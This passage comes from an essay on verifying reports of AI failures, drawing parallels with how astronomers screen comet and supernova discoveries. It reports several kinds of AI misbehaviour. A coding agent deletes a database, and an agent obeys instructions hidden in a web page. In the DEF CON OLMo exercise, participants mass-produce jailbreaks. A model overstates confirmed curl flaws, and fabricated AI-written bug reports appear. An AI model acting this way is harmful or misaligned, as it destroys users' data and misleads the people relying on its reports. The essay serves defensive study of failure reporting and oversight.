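It makes sense for the checker to start by rerunning the exact conversation on the original version, with the same memory and tools. If the failure appears, the checker can then change one thing at a time. If it doesn't, the next step is to look for differences between the checker's set-up and the user's before concluding that the user was wrong.

### Grades of confirmation

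"Confirmed" can mean several things for an AI failure, and a clearinghouse should record which of them applies.

| Confirmation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript matches the provider's log | The conversation happened as the user described | Whether the failure would happen again |
| The reporter reproduces the failure | It recurs under the reporter's conditions | Whether the cause is peculiar to that account |
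| A stranger reproduces it | It does not depend on the reporter's account or honesty | How many other people encounter it |
| It also occurs on other models | Other providers may need to act | Whether the models share a cause |
| Somebody finds the cause | Engineers can predict when it will happen and test a fix | Whether something else can cause the same symptom |

Evidence lower in the table is usually more useful, but the grades don't have to be reached in order. A stranger may reproduce a failure from an unauthenticated transcript, and once that has happened several times, it hardly matters whether the original was genuine. Being unable to reproduce a problem on other models is not evidence against the report. The Claude Code bug, for example, was in the software around the model, so it could not have appeared in another company's product.

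A match with the log may be the only confirmation available for a failure that depended on a momentary state of the server, but it is still much better evidence than a screenshot. Similarly, the Minor Planet Center keeps observations of an object seen on only one night, although it does not give the object a new designation.

The table leaves out how often the failure happens, so the checker should record that separately, along with the number of runs. An engineer can learn much more from "reproduced by a stranger, 4 times in 200" than from "reproduced". The checker should also decide what counts as a failure before starting. Otherwise, after fifty harmless noodle recipes, they may start to count a vague mention of nuts as the failure.

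Finding the cause of a failure is the closest equivalent to computing an orbit, because other people then know exactly where to look. Once Anthropic understood the Claude Code bug, anyone with the affected version could have left a session for more than an hour, resumed it and watched for the problem. The failure had seemed erratic but was now easy to produce on demand, and in such cases a few well-chosen tests can be more informative than thousands of reruns that miss the triggering conditions.

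### A severe failure that one person has seen

Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's database, and this kind of failure happens once in 100,000 sessions. A tester would need to run about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. But if customers run a million sessions a day, the provider's logs for one day should contain about ten such deletions. Searching those logs for the command that deleted the database would be far quicker than trying to reproduce the failure.

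The provider first has to save the evidence, including the model version and the log of every command, before routine cleanup removes it. If the log matches the report, the deletion is confirmed, even if nobody can reproduce it. Engineers can then try to reproduce it in a sandbox, on a copy of the data. Meanwhile, the provider could make the agent ask before deleting anything large. This delays users by a few seconds and is easy to undo if the cause turns out to be something else.

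Astronomers also act on serious possibilities before they are certain. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. By 18 February 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 had risen to 3.1%, according to the Minor Planet Center. Astronomers published this risk without claiming that the asteroid would hit, and by 23 February further observations had ruled out the 2032 impact. An AI clearinghouse could likewise describe a case as "severe, authenticated, not yet reproduced" and keep it open.

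Some existing rules exclude failures that happen only occasionally. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme that pays people for finding safety problems. One category covers text, for example on a web page, that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. To qualify, the hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, though it would hijack about 200 agents if a thousand read the text.

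The threshold does limit the work of checking, since an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. It also applies to rewards, and OpenAI may well act on reports that don't earn one. For other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, the programme requires "plausible and material harm" and sets no minimum frequency, which is a better test for something like a deleted database.

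### Detecting invented or edited transcripts

Anyone can type a shocking answer and attribute it to a chatbot, so if other people can't reproduce a reported failure, somebody has to check whether the conversation took place. The simplest way is to look up the conversation in the provider's log by its time or number, but only the provider can do this, and it may prefer to deny an embarrassing failure.

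A provider could delete a conversation and still be able to authenticate a user's transcript of it later. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that logs the time of each request to a model, along with a hash of the prompt and of the response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character produces a completely different code. If a provider kept such a log, a checker could calculate the hashes for a user's transcript and see whether they match the logged ones.

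However, removing a child's name for privacy also changes the hash. If each message had its own hash, the unedited messages would still match. An independent body could receive a copy of the hashes every day to prevent the provider from quietly altering its log. The provider could also digitally sign each conversation a user exports, so that outsiders could check the file without asking anyone.

Another method could use the model itself to test a user's transcript. Karvonen and colleagues developed it to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate them again.

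The checker feeds the whole transcript into the same model and calculates which token the model should have picked at each point. In a genuine transcript, more than 98% of the tokens match. Rounding causes the mismatches, and at those points there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. An invented answer should contain many tokens that score far below the expected ones. The method should also catch a user who coaxed the model into misbehaving and then deleted those prompts, because the answer would no longer fit the text before it.

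A checker needs the seed to confirm a rare failure, because the seed lets them verify that the random numbers selected the unlikely words. Without it, they can only calculate how likely the model was to give this answer, and a real rare failure looks just as unlikely as a fake.

A small edit is harder to detect because single tokens rarely provide enough evidence, yet changing one word could make a safe recipe dangerous. The method also requires the model and the seed, so for a closed commercial model, only the provider or an auditor it gives access to can run the check.

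*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) proposes a check that takes less computation, in which validators regenerate randomly chosen segments of an answer. It works only with the same seed, software and type of hardware. If somebody has altered one of five segments and two validators each check one at random, the chance that either finds it is only 36%, so for a single serious report it would be better to check the whole answer.

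### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

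The panel asked whether a problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The organizers had deliberately made the documentation's claims impossibly ambitious so that there would be plenty to disprove.

Participants had to submit a set of prompts and answers and argue that together they contradicted a claim in the documentation. A single bad answer did not count as proof of a systematic flaw, because any language model will sometimes fail. Suppose the documentation said that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. One request getting through is consistent with that claim, but if five out of twenty get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong for requests of that kind. If it were true, that would happen only about once in 700,000 such tests.

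That calculation is valid only if the twenty requests were not chosen because they failed. Someone who tries 2,000 requests against the same filter should get about twenty failures even if the claim is true, and could present only those. This would not have worked at DEF CON, because the system recorded every prompt and answer. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. A user who reports an ordinary chatbot failure has usually made other attempts, and there is no record of them unless the provider can supply one.

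Many participants were used to computer security, where one successful break-in proves a vulnerability exists. They sent in single prompts that got a harmful answer and were frustrated when the panel rejected their submissions. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

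The small rewards kept people involved. One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, earned some of the $50 rewards and was frustrated when the panel stopped paying for jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus, bringing his total to $2,350. The documentation implied that OLMo could handle legal questions, but another participant, a policy researcher, showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute changed the documentation to exclude legal advice.

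Reviewing two hundred reports was a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small peer review. To save time, the panel started with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first stage, usually because they demonstrated a well-known kind of failure.

Much of the remaining work came from poor preparation. The organizers had assembled the event in three months from four separate pieces of software. There was no template for a good report, so the panel had to explain the requirements to people one by one. Participants also couldn't mark individual answers as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. Automatic scoring was available, but it caused more confusion than it resolved.

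The panel also discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive than expected. When a second model, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, the system was supposed to issue a fixed refusal. Instead, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. This setting, which participants could not see, partly caused the failures in many reports. Someone who tested OLMo and WildGuard in a different arrangement might have failed to reproduce them.

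Some decisions depended on knowledge that computer scientists don't usually have, such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous or whether a legal answer was wrong. The panel had experts on hand, and most participants were hackers with similar interests, which helped. Ordinary users would report failures in medicine, tax law and dozens of other fields. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company without the expertise to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

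## Dividing the screening between volunteers and machines

The experts at DEF CON had a lot of work with 200 reports in two days. A telescope that searches for supernovae can produce thousands of candidates in a night, far more than its astronomers can look at. Several surveys therefore let software throw out most of the false candidates and ask volunteers to vote on the rest. The volunteers' task is closer to judging reports of AI failures than to filing them, because they don't search the sky themselves.

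### Volunteers who vote on images

The software subtracts an older image of the same patch of sky from the new one. Unchanged stars and galaxies disappear, and a new object remains as a dot. But a slight misalignment or a camera fault also leaves marks, and most candidates are artefacts of this kind. Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website for public research projects, see the new image, the old image and the difference side by side, and decide whether the dot is a real object.

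An early project of this kind used images from the Palomar Transient Factory, a survey in California. Two to four of the survey's astronomers had been looking through about 500 candidates a night. *Galaxy Zoo Supernovae* (Smith, Lynn and colleagues, 2010) describes how volunteers did the same job by answering up to four questions about each candidate. Each volunteer's answers gave the candidate a score of −1 for an artefact, 1 for a probable variable star or 3 for a likely supernova. The website averaged the scores and stopped collecting votes on a candidate after a little over ten if the average was clearly high or low, or after about twenty if it wasn't.

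Between April and July 2010, more than 2,500 people classified nearly 14,000 candidates. Their average score was positive for 93% of the roughly 140 supernovae that astronomers confirmed by spectrum. Every high-scoring candidate with a spectrum was a supernova. Both results somewhat overstate the volunteers' accuracy, because astronomers were less likely to take spectra of low-scoring candidates and had not yet taken spectra of most high-scoring ones. Asteroids also scored well, since an asteroid in a single image looks just like a supernova.

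Supernova Hunters began in July 2016 with images from the Pan-STARRS survey. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, gave every detection a score between 0 and 1, and volunteers normally saw only those that scored above 0.436. In an early batch, experts judged 1,403 of the 3,384 candidates above this cut-off to be real. At least seven volunteers looked at each image, and the image's human score was the share who voted "real".

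*A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) averaged the network's score with the share of volunteers who voted for the candidate. If the network gave a candidate 0.5 and six of seven volunteers voted for it, its combined score was 0.68. The table compares the methods on a later batch, with each method's cut-off set to let through the same share of false candidates.

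| False candidates let through | Real ones missed by volunteers | Missed by the network | Missed by the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 90% | 59% |
| 5% | 56% | 70% | 36% |
| 10% | 46% | 47% | 24% |

The comparison slightly understates the network's performance, because the network had already removed the easy cases. Still, the average of the two scores was clearly better than either alone, because people and software made different mistakes. The correlation between their scores was only 0.24 in the first batch and 0.12 in the second. The network often misclassified very bright objects, which were scarce in its training data, while volunteers did best on them. For one week the team lowered the network's cut-off to 0.3. This let through a supernova with a score of 0.39, which volunteers would not normally have seen, and every volunteer who saw it voted "real".

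Experts checked the candidates with the most support, typically above 80%, and removed the roughly 10% that were false. By December 2016 the project had sent more than 450 candidates to the Transient Name Server. Astronomers had confirmed only two as supernovae by then, but many of the others may also have been real, because confirmation requires a spectrum and telescope time is scarce.

Kilonova Seekers, which started in July 2023, uses images from GOTO, a set of 32 small telescopes on La Palma and in Australia. A kilonova is the glow from a collision involving a neutron star, and it peaks after about a day, so the screening has to be quick. In the first six months, about 2,000 volunteers cast 643,124 votes, typically taking five seconds per vote, and discovered 20 transients (Killestein, Kelsey and colleagues, 2024, *Kilonova Seekers*). Astronomers had identified six of these by the time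 of the paper, five as supernovae and one as a flaring star in our galaxy.

The volunteers' success depended heavily on brightness. Of 354 known supernovae that appeared in the project, 259 got enough votes to pass, including all of the very brightest. GOTO's own classifier did clearly better than the volunteers on faint asteroids, although it had the advantage of training on asteroids. The organisers had tested a "maybe" button but removed it because people chose it more than half the time.

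### What eight votes can show

GOTO's astronomers now receive a candidate from the volunteers once at least eight people have voted and at least 80% of them think it is real. Lyman, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Gravitational-wave Optical Transient Observer (GOTO) data pipeline and workflow*, give this as the current rule. Six votes out of eight are only 75%, so a candidate with eight votes needs at least seven in favour. If each volunteer votes "real" with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

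8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸

where the first term is the chance of exactly seven votes in favour and the second is the chance of all eight.

| Candidate | p | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| False, and each volunteer is wrong 20% of the time | 0.2 | About 1 in 12,000 |
| Real, and each volunteer is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 81% |
| An artefact that fools 70% of people | 0.7 | 26% |

The first row's excellent result depends on the assumption that every false candidate is equally deceptive. If a quarter of them fool 70% of people and the rest fool only about 3%, volunteers are still wrong 20% of the time on average, but about one false candidate in 16 passes. Three volunteers whose mistakes were independent would do better if all three had to agree, letting through only one false candidate in 125.

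More votes don't reliably solve the problem. With 80 votes instead of eight, the artefact that fools 70% of people would pass only about 3% of the time. But an artefact that fools 85% would pass over 90% of the time, up from 66% with eight votes. A larger crowd mostly makes the majority's opinion more certain to prevail, whether or not it is right.

A candidate's chance of passing also depends on when the votes are counted. In the project's first months, each image stayed up until it had 15 votes. If a candidate can pass at any point between the eighth vote and the fifteenth, the real one in the table has a 97% chance of passing instead of 81%, and the artefact's chance rises from 26% to 44%.

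Kilonova Seekers had an artefact of this kind. A cosmic ray, a fast particle that hits the camera, can leave a bright spot that looks a bit like a star. Volunteers overwhelmingly voted that these spots were real, even though the project's guide explained what they were. Each GOTO image combines several exposures, usually four, so the organisers began showing the individual exposures as well, rather than asking for more votes. A cosmic ray appears in only one exposure, which makes it easy to recognise.

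Volunteers can also be useful because they know less than the experts. On 4 October 2024, GOTO recorded a bright new object, GOTO0650. It was a dwarf nova, a pair of stars that flares up when gas from one collects around the other, and it had become about 2,500 times brighter. GOTO's team had put it on hold because older images showed a faint point of light at the same position, and the team mainly looks for explosions in other galaxies. The volunteers saw only the images, so they didn't have that reason to hesitate. About three and a half hours after the detection, GOTO0650 reached the required number of votes, with 90% in favour. A telescope took the first follow-up images half an hour later.

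In *GOTO065054+593624*, Killestein, Ramsay and colleagues (2025) think astronomers might otherwise have missed the object entirely. This is only one case, and a project naturally publicises its successes. But eight more astronomers with the same interests and catalogues might well have put the object on hold too.

### How automated surveys took over comet discovery

Comet discoveries are the longest record of how amateurs fare once machines start searching the whole sky. The totals below come from the yearly counts in the Catalogue of Comet Discoveries, an online list that counts comets found with the Sun-watching spacecraft SOHO and STEREO separately from the rest.

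| Period | Comets per year | Found by amateurs per year | Amateurs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1996 | 12 | 4.4 | 37% |
| 2020–2025 | 64 | 3.7 | 6% |

In 2025, amateurs found three of 49 comets. *Discovery of comets and asteroids by amateurs in 2026* (Maury, 2026) gives a slightly higher amateur share, five of 62, because it includes asteroids on comet-like orbits. The professional programmes Pan-STARRS, ATLAS and Catalina found 49 of the 62.

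The amateurs' share has fallen sharply, but the number of comets they find has hardly changed. The surveys mostly added comets that were too faint or too distant for amateurs. Amateurs have also had to improve a great deal to keep up. In the early period they found 25 of their 31 comets by eye, but the only visual discovery since 2011 was in 2018. Don Machholz, who shared in it, found 12 comets and spent about 750 hours at the telescope for each.

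Amateurs' share of comet discoveries had also fluctuated before automation. According to *Amateur Astronomers and the IAU Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams*, amateurs found no comets for three and a half years from the end of 1948, while professional searches in Czechoslovakia and California dominated.

Amateurs' share of comet discoveries depends heavily on who counts as a discoverer. Knapen (2011), in *Scientific collaborations in astronomy between amateurs and professionals*, puts it at only about 1% of some 200 comets a year. His total includes the SOHO comets, but his 1% evidently leaves out most of the volunteers who found them in the spacecraft's images. In 2007, for example, the catalogue lists 55 ordinary comets and 169 from SOHO and STEREO. If volunteers found 95% of the SOHO and STEREO comets, as they did for SOHO's comets overall, then amateurs, including these volunteers,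 found nearly three quarters of that year's comets. Many had moved from searching the sky to searching professional images.

Amateurs with telescopes do best where the surveys rarely look. The surveys usually avoid the sky close to the Sun, and the far south has only one professional survey. The MAPS team finds roughly one comet for every forty new near-Earth asteroids, but in 2025 Gennady Borisov found three comets and only 12 such asteroids, which Maury attributes to where Borisov chose to search. Other amateurs look through images from the spacecraft camera SWAN, in which Michael Mattiazzo and others found comet C/2025 F2.

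### The Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has the largest digital camera ever built. Its software compares every new image with older ones and sends a public alert within about two minutes for each change it detects. The observatory issued its first 800,000 alerts on 24 February 2026. In *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory launches real-time discovery machine*, Groff and Suter (2026) expect up to 7 million a night. The observatory's ten-year survey had officially begun by the end of June, according to the US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

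Collecting eight votes on each of 7 million nightly alerts would take 56 million votes a night. Wright and colleagues estimated that 100,000 people in a project like theirs might cast 350,000 votes a night, 1/160 of the number needed. Software services called brokers therefore sort the alerts and send each group of astronomers the ones it wants.

Volunteers can still help train the software. Artefacts outnumbered real objects by about nine to one in early Rubin data before any filtering, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026). To measure this, 35 team members labelled more than 11,000 detections. The Rubin Difference Detectives project has since opened similar work to the public to improve the neural network that rejects artefacts. More than 1,300 people had joined by December 2025, according to LSST:UK's *Wanted* (2025).

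A volunteer's label, right or wrong, can now affect millions of later decisions. If Rubin's volunteers mistook cosmic rays for stars, as Kilonova Seekers volunteers did, the network would learn to make the same mistake, so combining its score with the volunteers' votes would help much less.

People also still look for things that are hard to define in advance. In Rubin Comet Catchers, volunteers search for asteroids with a haze or a tail, and they had made 2 million classifications by October 2025. The organisers added images of the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, which the volunteers correctly identified. Recognising one comet is not much evidence that volunteers can avoid false alarms, though Lintott (2025) takes the project's results as proof of this in *Rubin Comet Catchers passes 2 million classifications*.

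### Monitors that scan all the traffic

An AI provider is in a similar position to Rubin because it can run software over every conversation it stores. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without the private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Staff can then study the groups without reading the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

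Newer tools look for failures more directly, such as the ones that Sharma and colleagues used on Claude conversations and Sheahan on ChatGPT conversations.

There is a good case that these tools make user reports superfluous. In the earlier example, a subtly wrong drug dose occurs 100 times a day, and the first user report takes 2.7 years on average to arrive. A monitor that recognised half of the wrong doses would flag about 50 on the first day. Monitors would also flag failures that users like, such as flattery, and could compare thousands of people's conversations to detect a bias that no single user could see.

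A provider may not need a report button even to collect users' complaints. Hong and colleagues found that people complain in the conversation itself more often than they press the dislike button, so a provider that scans conversations already has those complaints.

But a monitor can use only what is in the record, and users know at least three things that may not be there. The first is what they wanted. If someone asks a coding assistant to "clean up the old project" and it deletes a folder, the log shows the deletion but not whether the user wanted the folder gone. A good monitor could often work this out from the rest of the conversation.

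Users may also know the facts themselves. If a chatbot says that a village clinic is open on Saturdays, a woman who works there knows when that is wrong. A monitor with web access can check many such statements, but it can't check claims about the contents of an employer's private handbook or a label in the user's hand.

Users' knowledge of what happened afterwards is the hardest to replace, because the outcome usually comes after the conversation has ended. A user might follow a chatbot's instructions for repairing a boiler, thank it, and find water on the floor the next morning, yet still look satisfied in the logs. Sharma and colleagues could usually learn of later harm only when users came back and mentioned it. A provider could learn more by asking users, a day or two later, whether the advice had worked.

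Monitors also have gaps unrelated to what users know. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups with too few people, so a failure that affected five users would not appear. Other monitors depend on somebody deciding what to look for, and in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for mental distress. No provider can scan the conversations of people who run an open model on their own computers. When a provider finds an embarrassing failure, outsiders learn of it only if the provider tells them, whereas a user can report it to anyone.

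The supernova projects found that the two sources are most useful together. The Pan-STARRS team recovered a supernova because it lowered the network's cut-off for images that people were going to look at anyway. A provider could likewise lower its monitor's cut-off for conversations that users report. The monitor might normally need a score of 0.9 to raise an alarm, since even a small rate of false alarms would produce an unmanageable number across a billion conversations. For the few thousand that users have complained about, 0.4 could be enough.

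Judging by GOTO, people would probably still have to screen the reports that pass automatic checks. In the summer of 2025, GOTO's automatic checks reduced nearly 10,000 new sources a day to 123, and astronomers found that about half of those were junk.

### Volunteers and language models as judges

The reports also need screening, and a provider or clearinghouse could ask volunteers to vote on them. Voting on reports would take far more time than voting on images. A popular chatbot might receive 1,000 reports a day. If a volunteer needs five minutes to read a conversation and the user's complaint, eight votes on each report would take 667 hours of volunteer time a day. The volunteers of Kilonova Seekers spent roughly 900 hours voting in six months.

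Most users would also not want eight strangers to read their conversations. Volunteers could screen conversations whose owners had agreed to it, or versions that reproduce the failure without the private parts. Some reports would still need experts, because a fluent answer with a slightly wrong dose can look right to a lay reader, just as a cosmic ray can look like a star. One pharmacist would be more useful for these reports than eight lay volunteers. If 70% of lay volunteers find the answer acceptable, there is a 26% chance that at least seven of the eight will reject a correct report.

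The volunteers might do nearly as well as the pharmacist if they saw the official dosage table next to the answer. As with the cosmic rays, giving volunteers better evidence may be easier than finding more skilled ones. For a coding assistant, the evidence could be the list of commands it ran.

Language models are the obvious alternative to volunteers, and OpenAI already uses an automated grader in its simulated deployments. Models can screen thousands of reports in minutes, and a provider can run them on private conversations without showing them to anyone. But eight votes from one model are not independent. If the model has learned the wrong dose, it will probably approve the answer nearly every time, and the unanimous result will look like strong evidence. The danger is greatest when the judge is the model that gave the answer or a closely related one.

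Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. This is probably partly because models learn from much the same text, including many of the same errors.

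Before relying on any group of judges, a clearinghouse can give them several hundred reports that experts have already decided and count how often they are wrong about the same ones. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that a mediocre judge with unusual errors can be more useful than a second excellent judge that repeats the first one's mistakes. A language model and a person may therefore make a better pair than two language models, as long as the person doesn't ask a model how to vote.

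Judges can also be more independent if they see different evidence. In the peanut case, one judge could compare the recipe with the user's allergies without seeing the assistant's reply or its apology. Another could read the whole conversation and decide whether the user had asked for peanuts. A third could check the recipe collection for the source of the sauce. If they disagreed, an expert should look at the report before anyone rejects it, because with GOTO0650, too, the people with the most information were the ones who hesitated.

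## Keeping false alarms and careless reports under control

Most reports of new comets are wrong. The estimate already mentioned from the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams (CBAT), five false reports for every real one, means that about 83% are mistaken. David Levy, an amateur who has discovered or co-discovered 22 comets, cites the bureau as saying that more than 90% of "first-time comet reports" are spurious.

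CBAT's estimate covers everyone, including people who have found comets before, while Levy is probably referring to people reporting a comet for the first time. Both can be right if experienced observers' reports are true much more often. If half of all reports came from beginners and 10% of those were true, about 23% of the rest would have to be true to match CBAT's estimate. Both estimates are old and rough, since neither source gives the counts behind its figure and CBAT still asks observers on its page what kind of film they used.

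False comet reports waste scarce time on professional telescopes. CBAT therefore advises finders to ask a local observatory or an experienced amateur to check privately first. It also tells them not to post the discovery online, where it could send inexperienced people searching for something that isn't there. For AI failures, the scarce resource is the time of people who can judge a report.

### Common causes of false reports

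The ghost image of a bright star is often a hundred or more times fainter than the star. According to the British Astronomical Association's *Guidelines for comet discovery reporting*, last updated in 2009, the ghost can appear in several exposures and even move, depending on how the camera is mounted. A false alarm about an AI can be just as persistent. An assistant may be rude in every new conversation because the user once told it to be and has since forgotten.

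The table matches common causes of false AI reports with the astronomers' mistakes.

| Cause | Example | Similar mistake in astronomy | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The assistant threatens a user who asked it to play a kidnapper | Ghost image | Read the conversation from the start |
| Planted instructions | The assistant insults the user because of a forgotten saved setting | Ghost image | Try an account with default settings |
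| Known limit | With web search off, the assistant does not know yesterday's election result | Known comet | Look in the provider's documentation |
| Correct but unwelcome answer | The assistant tells a user that they owe tax, and they do | Galaxy that looks like a comet | Consult an independent source |
| Misread instructions | The user asks for files from "last week", meaning the past seven days, and gets those from the previous calendar week | Single sighting | Ask again in clearer words |
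| Mistaken belief about the model | The assistant mentions the user's town, and the user concludes that it listens through the microphone | Single sighting | Look for a simpler explanation, such as a location setting |

Levy's test for a ghost image is to move the telescope slightly and see whether the "comet" shifts. A similar test for an AI failure is to try the same request on an account with default settings, which changes the user's setup but not the model.

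Some of these reports still contain a real failure. The assistant should not obey an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page, and it should not give working instructions for a bomb, even when playing a fictional kidnapper.

Known limits are the easiest category for a provider to abuse. When Anthropic's model Mythos searched the data-transfer program curl for security flaws in May 2026, it listed five as confirmed. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said three of these were shortcomings that its documentation already described. Curl's documentation is specific enough to show whether a reported flaw is a known limit. But a provider could use a chatbot's standard warning that it "can make mistakes" to dismiss almost any report, so a clearinghouse should reject a report as a known limit only if the provider has described that particular limit.

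### Screening when few reports are true

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports of AI failures, of which 1% are true. Its first screen accepts 90% of the true reports and rejects 95% of the false ones. A second screen is equally accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
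| After one screen | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After two screens | 81 | About 25 | 77% |

If false reports outnumber true ones 99 to 1, a screen that passes 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones still leaves about 5.5 false reports for every true one. Each such screen multiplies the ratio of true to false reports by 18 (0.90/0.05), so a second one would leave about 3.3 true reports for every false one.

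After one screen, the clearinghouse has only about as many true reports for each false one as CBAT starts with. If CBAT's staff used the same screen, 78% of the reports that passed would be true.

The second screen works this well only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If it repeated many of the first screen's mistakes and rejected only half of the 495 remaining false reports, about 248 would still get through.

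Two screens also reject 19 of the 100 true reports. Losing a report of a common failure matters little, because somebody else will report it soon. But the only report of a rare, severe failure could be among the 19. If five of the true reports concern severe failures such as a deleted database, there is a 65% chance that the screens reject at least one of them.

A clearinghouse could instead check a report of severe harm if *either* screen accepts it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 reports allege severe harm, and five of those are true. The stricter rule passes about four true reports and one false one, while the looser rule passes almost all five true ones and about 48 false ones. Staff would have to check roughly 50 more false reports for each additional severe failure they caught. That is worth the effort if the failure destroys customers' data.

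In general, a report is worth checking if

chance that it is true × harm that a check could prevent > cost of the check

A $100 check that could prevent $100,000 of damage is worthwhile even if the report has only a 0.1% chance of being true. For a failure that does $500 of damage, the chance has to be at least 20%.

Once reporters know that severe cases get easier treatment, they have a reason to call every case severe. In a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg described people who label every report critical in the hope of a reward. He also considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Staff should therefore judge severity from the evidence, such as a log that contains a deletion command, and ignore the reporter's label.

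The clearinghouse would also need to know how many true reports its screens reject. It couldn't easily learn this by sampling the rejects, because the first screen rejects 9,415 reports, only ten of them true, and a random sample of 500 would probably include none of the ten. Staff could instead slip 100 reports of already confirmed failures into the queue. If the screen accepted 90, they would know its acceptance rate for true reports to within about six percentage points. Staff could also include deliberately messy reports to see whether the screen rejects real failures because of bad writing.

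### Penalties for careless reporters

Astronomers also try to discourage careless reports. The British Astronomical Association threatens to blacklist anyone who reports more than two false discoveries in twelve months and has clearly not followed its guidelines. A blacklisted observer risks losing credit for later discoveries. The guidelines are still a draft, so it is unclear how often the association has carried out this threat.

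The Minor Planet Center has what it calls a "reputation based" system for comets. If an observing station reports a comet's haze around an object that turns out to be an asteroid, the Center may ignore that station's future reports of haze. This is harsher than the British rule, since one honest mistake could lead the Center to ignore reports of haze from everyone who uses the station.

The Sungrazer Project first emails people who report too many stars, cosmic rays and specks of noise, asking them to slow down. If they carry on, the project's administrator can remove them from the list of comet hunters, temporarily or permanently. Volunteers can dispute a decision about a comet by email, but the administrator or an official of one of the clearinghouses makes the final decision.

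The British rule punishes carelessness as well as error, which matters when most reports are false. If one report in six is true, a person's first three reports will all be false 58% of the time. If one in a hundred is true, the figure is 97%, and a rule that counted only false reports would blacklist nearly every AI user who had sent three reports.

These penalties suit people who expect to report again and hope to have a comet named after them. Most chatbot users who report a serious failure will probably do so only once, so a future ban hardly matters to them, and they have no past reports by which to judge their reliability. Even at the curl project, Stenberg writes, most reports come from people who have never contacted the project before.

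A reporter's good record can also mislead. In December 2023, someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne, a website where companies and projects receive security reports, sent curl a neat account of a serious flaw, along with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found nothing and asked where the flaw was. The reporter gave several invented answers, probably from a language model, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. It took him longer to recognise the report as nonsense because the reporter had a good reputation and presented it well.

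Ignoring newcomers would save a lot of work, but the clearinghouse could miss many true reports. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports come from regular reporters and 9,000 from newcomers, and each group sends 50 true ones. If the clearinghouse read only the regulars' reports, it would cut its work by 90% and lose half of the true reports. The lost half would probably include most failures that affect people with little interest in technology.

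The people worst affected by a failure may also look like the worst reporters. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may send ten long, confused messages in one night. A user with poor English may have a language model translate a complaint and end up sounding like a spammer. (Stenberg has no objection to using AI for translation.)

It would be safer to use a reporter's record to decide which reports to read first, while reserving some of each day's checks for randomly chosen newcomers. Those checks would also let staff estimate what share of newcomers' reports are true. Sungrazer requires volunteers to withdraw mistaken reports. Doing so should not lower a volunteer's standing, or people will stop admitting their mistakes.

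Some reporters will dispute a rejection. In February 2026, one appealed to MITRE, the organization that decides such disputes, after curl declined to list their finding as a vulnerability. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in May and June, then agreed with curl on 24 June. This was slow for a problem so unlikely that curl rated it "lower than LOW". AI users should still be able to appeal to an outside organization, because AI providers judge reports about their own products.

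### AI-written reports and the curl project

Language models have made it easy to write a long, convincing report of a problem that doesn't exist. The curl project is a good place to see the effects, because Stenberg has published figures for years.

Curl began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities this way and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many of the others were "AI slop", text that a model had made up and the sender had not checked.

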